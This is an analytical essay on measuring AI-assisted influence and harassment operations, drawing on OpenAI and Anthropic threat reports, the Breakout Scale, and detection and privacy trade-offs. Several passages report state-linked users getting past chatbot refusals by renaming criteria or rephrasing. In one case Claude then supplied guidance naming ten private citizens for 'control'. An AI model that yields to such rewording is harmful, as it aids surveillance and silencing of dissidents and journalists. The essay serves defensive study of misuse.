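| Five | Celebrities or politicians | Donald Trump repeated a claim about Google that a Russian state outlet had promoted |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Leaks of emails that Russia had hacked led the Democratic Party's chairwoman to resign |

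OpenAI categorizes influence operations by where their content spreads rather than by how many people see it. Its February 2026 report describes a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites ran some of its articles, so OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four. Another operation fed content to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One of its tweets had over 150,000 views, but OpenAI put the operation in the lower Category Three because no mainstream outlet picked up its content. This ranking makes sense if the danger is that propaganda will spread beyond its usual audience, but it would mislead anyone who took the categories as a measure of audience size.

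Nimmo is careful to say that the scale approximates an operation's potential impact, since a politician may repeat a false story and persuade nobody.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations. A social network usually discovers an operation once its posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see the planning and drafting beforehand. But once the operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and relies on public sources and data from other companies to find out what happened.

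| Operation | Category | What Anthropic found about its spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots tweets in Kenya | One | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Two | At least 8,913 articles, most with little engagement |
| A Turkish company's election platform in Malaysia | Two | About 1,000 fake accounts, no breakout |
| An exiled Iranian opposition group | Two | Stayed within the group's own media and accounts |
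| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Three | Sympathetic channels shared the content |
| Fake news for rural voters in Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several platforms, no sign of a wider audience |
| A campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Three | Ran on several platforms |
| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station |
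| News desks at Russian state media | None given | Ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text read on air |

Most of the content drew little or no engagement from real people. The operations that reached the most people had state media to broadcast their content. This fits Nimmo's comment to Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce and translate material but does not solve their main problem, which is getting it to people in a credible way.

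The ratings are low partly because Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build an audience. Anthropic chose the cases because they were novel or notable, so they are not a representative sample of all misuse.

Anthropic's Category Three ratings for the Bangladeshi and UAE operations look too high. Its stated reason for both is that the content appeared on several platforms, but under Nimmo's definition that is Category Two unless real people also spread it further. Anthropic rated the Malaysian operation Category Two on much the same evidence, so a difference of one category between two of its cases may mean very little.

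### Harm that a reach score misses

The UAE-linked operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, but much of its other work was not meant for the public. The user had Claude compile personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Other files covered UN special rapporteurs (independent experts who investigate human rights) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic links the operation to UAE officials with high confidence.

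Such a file could be used to prepare for a meeting or a smear. If an official used one to threaten a rapporteur in private, the threat would reach one person, and the operation would stay in the same category. Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached their intended readers, and there is no evidence that any rapporteur or journalist said less because of them.

The Category Four rating for the operation in the Central African Republic reflects the reach of its radio broadcasts. In the operation's most dangerous request, the user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Such an accusation could do harm even if only one military commander read it. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources.

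The same user also pressured the radio station's own staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and a procedure for dismissing staff after three strikes. The operators scored journalists' articles and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user renamed the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. If a journalist dropped a critical story for fear of a third strike, that would be a chilling effect.

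The clearest plan to silence people is in a separate section of Anthropic's report, on surveillance, which gives no reach ratings. A China-based user who was trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria also planned a campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, particularly those at the *Uyghur Post*. The plan combined mass reporting, bot networks and efforts to discredit the journalists as a foreign front. Anthropic does not say whether anyone carried it out. If the mass reporting had worked, the journalists' posts would have disappeared while the attackers published almost nothing, so there would have been little content to rate. In another surveillance case, an Iranian unit used Claude to build a bot that files mass reports on Telegram.

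Classifying these cases as surveillance is reasonable, since that was most of what the users did. But anyone who reads only the chapter on influence operations will underestimate how often state-linked users try to silence people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more generally that the Breakout Scale suits operations that aim to go viral but has limits when wide exposure is not the goal.

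### OpenAI's reports in 2026

OpenAI's February report assigns a numbered category to three operations with Russian links but not to China's "cyber special operations" against dissidents, and does not explain why. The Chinese case ends with a section called "Impact and effects", rather than "Impact" as in the other three, which reports low view counts alongside the user's claims that dissidents had posted less or given up. A description is more useful than a number for an operation like this, but it is harder to compare with other cases.

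The company's later reports do not fill the gap. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts. One group wrote comments against American tariffs and harassed Chinese dissidents. OpenAI rated it Category One because its posts stayed on one platform and drew little response. The other group campaigned against American data centres and tried to harass at least four Chinese commentators, including the dissident Li Ying. It asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. OpenAI gave this group no category and did not report what happened to any of the targets.

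In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed a fake research institute at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI said the operation mattered less for its audience than for the infrastructure it had built, including an invented "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. This shows that OpenAI is willing to consider more than reach when it judges an operation, though here it was interested in the operators' future capacity to persuade.

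The October report concerned Russian and Iranian front organisations, and its findings were again about reach. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts. The operators' own reports also claimed a response from a member of the European Parliament.

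### Signs of an attempt to silence someone

Companies could look for attacks on individuals in the records they already search for propaganda. The most obvious sign is a named target who appears repeatedly. Anthropic found operators who stored instructions in files and reused them over hundreds of sessions, so a company can often see that a user has returned to the same person for weeks.

A second sign is a file of personal details that would not help anyone argue with the target. In another of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a China-based user had Claude fill in templates on religious leaders and Chinese people abroad. Each template had a field for leverage over the person, which the user called a "grab handle".

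Other signs are repeated abuse written in many voices and requests for complaints about posts that the user provoked or invented. Companies should also record what users do after a refusal. Claude refused to produce a "stability maintenance" report for a user linked to Chinese police, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". That term could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. A user who returns after a refusal with the same names and softer wording deserves a closer look than one who gives up.

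Requests show only what a user intends, so a company would also need information from outside. Targets could send in the abuse they receive, and the company could search its model's past output for matches. OpenAI already does the reverse, searching social media for text its model produced. After one user in the Rybar case generated seven tweets from a single prompt, investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Matching works only if the company has kept the conversation and the attacker has not rewritten the text. Attackers could also send in fabricated messages to get a critic banned from a chatbot, as they already do on social networks.

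Platforms hold the best evidence on mass reporting. They know how many complaints an account received, how many came from new accounts, and whether moderators later reversed a restriction. OpenAI acknowledges that it could not check some claims in the Chinese case because only platforms had the evidence. If X had shared the dates of the complaints against Hui Bo, the dissident whose account it restricted, OpenAI might have been able to tell whether the complaints led to the restriction.

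The last thing to measure is whether the target publishes less after the attack than similar people whom nobody attacked.

### One operation, two scores

In this invented example, a firm working for a provincial governor attacks a reporter who covers water contracts. It has a chatbot write 2,000 posts and publishes them from 40 fake accounts on X. It also sends the reporter private messages containing her home address and files 900 false complaints. X suspends her account for 12 days. Only the fake accounts share the posts.

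For reach, this is Category One, with one platform and no breakout. The harm score rates four things from 0 (none) to 3 (severe).

| Harm to the target | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Messages give her home address | 3 |
| Persistence | Seven weeks, with new accounts after each block | 2 |
| Lost reach | A 12-day suspension | 2 |
| Lost speech | From eight articles a month to three | 2 |

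Over the same period, similar reporters went from eight articles a month to seven. The change that the attack might explain is therefore

(3 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −4 articles a month,

or half of the reporter's usual output. The operation scores 9 out of 12 for harm and the lowest possible category for reach.

Neither Category One nor Category Six of the Breakout Scale describes the operation well. It is in Category One if the suspension doesn't count. But Category Six includes any "concrete action", and Nimmo counted a resignation as one, so the suspension could count too. That would put the operation in the same category as the hack of the Democratic Party.

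The total harm score also doesn't distinguish a reporter who is badly treated but keeps publishing from one who publishes less, though the two outcomes call for different responses. If the reporter had ignored the threats and kept writing eight articles a month, the operation would still have scored 7. It would be better to publish the four scores separately. Only the last is relevant to a chilling effect, and even that one is ambiguous. She may have written less because she was spending her days on appeals to X, so someone would have to ask her the reason.

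An AI company that spotted the operation would know about the drafts and perhaps the address, but it would learn of the suspension or the missing articles only if X or the reporter told it. It should mark those scores as unknown, because readers would take a zero to mean that it had checked.

### Telling harassment from criticism

Most people who write angrily about a named person are not harassing anyone. Tenants organise letters to a landlord, and biographers collect files on unwilling subjects. Campaigners may ask for a hundred differently worded emails to a minister. Their content can look the same as a harasser's, and harassment is rare enough that most users flagged by even a very accurate detector would be innocent.

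Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has ten million users and 200 of them are running harassment campaigns. A detector catches 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 180 harassers and about 10,000 innocent people, so the share of flagged users who are harassers is

180 ÷ 10,180 ≈ 1.8%.

Now suppose the company acts only when a target has also sent in matching messages, which happens for half of the flagged harassers and 1% of the innocent users. That leaves 90 harassers and 100 innocent people, so nearly half of the remaining cases are real, but the company now misses 110 of the 200 campaigns. It is likely to miss targets who were too frightened to report anything or did not know which company to contact.

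A human reviewer could reduce wrongful bans, mainly by considering who has power over whom. Receiving a hundred emails is part of a minister's job, but a refugee who gets that many from a police unit is being threatened. However, reviewers often have to guess who the user is, and some users in Anthropic's cases hid behind VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts.

### Operators who leave

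Monitoring works only while an attacker uses a model that a company is watching. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic made things difficult for them. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

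Trends in AI companies' threat reports are hard to interpret. If Anthropic caught half as many harassment campaigns next year, there might be fewer campaigns, or the operators might have switched to running models on their own servers, which Anthropic can't monitor. Reports from targets would help, because targets receive the messages whichever model wrote them.

Some operators keep using monitored models despite the risk of detection. The Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT through VPNs even though good Chinese models were available, and OpenAI could not say why. Monitoring will probably keep catching operators who are careless or want the best model, and miss more of the disciplined police units that worry dissidents most.

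### Records about victims

To tell whether an attack worked, someone has to keep track of the person attacked. That is a minor intrusion for a newspaper reporter whose articles are public, but a serious one for an exile who posts under a false name in a forum of 200 people. Hackers or a court order could expose a database of dissidents who have gone quiet, with the dates and the messages that preceded their silence. The police unit that attacked them could then use it to see which attacks worked.

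Targets could instead keep their own records and share only the result, such as a fall from 20 posts a week to 8. A company could then publish totals, such as 20 of 60 participating targets having posted less. Totals protect people less in small communities, where "one of three Uyghur editors" might identify the editor. Participation must be voluntary, so the totals could be biased in the same way as the surveys of women journalists.

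### When monitoring frightens users

Looking for these signs requires scanning every user's conversations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports describe in detail what users typed, and readers may reasonably wonder who can see their own chats. Some innocent users have particular reason to worry because their activity resembles a harasser's, such as a woman documenting a violent ex-husband's movements for a court or a reporter compiling a file on a general. They may stop asking the chatbot for help if they expect to be banned or reported to the police.

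Chatbot users might react more strongly than the Wikipedia readers in Penney's study, since people tell a chatbot more about themselves than they reveal by opening an article, and usually from an account tied to their email address. Evidence on whether threat reports have a chilling effect is hard to find.

Surveillance deters only people who suspect it, as the deterrence inequality shows. For example, two users would each gain 10 units from asking a question but lose 200 if it got them into trouble. The first faces an 8% chance of trouble but thinks nobody is watching, so they expect no loss and ask. The second faces no chance of trouble but has heard a false rumour that the company passes chats to the police, and puts the chance at 8%. Their expected loss is 16, which exceeds the gain, so they stay silent. This is why Penney looked for a change when newspapers revealed the NSA's surveillance,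 rather than when the surveillance began.

Secret surveillance can do great harm without chilling anyone. The Malian platform was built to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and to write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. A Malian who has never heard of it will speak as freely as before, and may be arrested for what they say. Others may grow cautious when they hear about the arrest, even if they never learn how the police chose their target.

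Keeping its monitoring secret would be a poor way for an AI company to avoid frightening its users. Secret monitoring would not deter harassers, and users would have no chance to object to it. If it later leaked, people would have to guess how far it went, and in Penney's theory uncertainty makes chilling worse.

A company would do better to explain which signs lead a person to read a conversation, who that person is, and how many flagged users turned out to have done nothing wrong. An innocent user could then see that their risk is small. Harassers would learn from this too, so the company should leave out the exact thresholds. It could test the explanation by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing only the total number in each half who went on to ask about sensitive subjects. A lower total among those who saw it would mean that the explanation had frightened users rather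 than reassured them.
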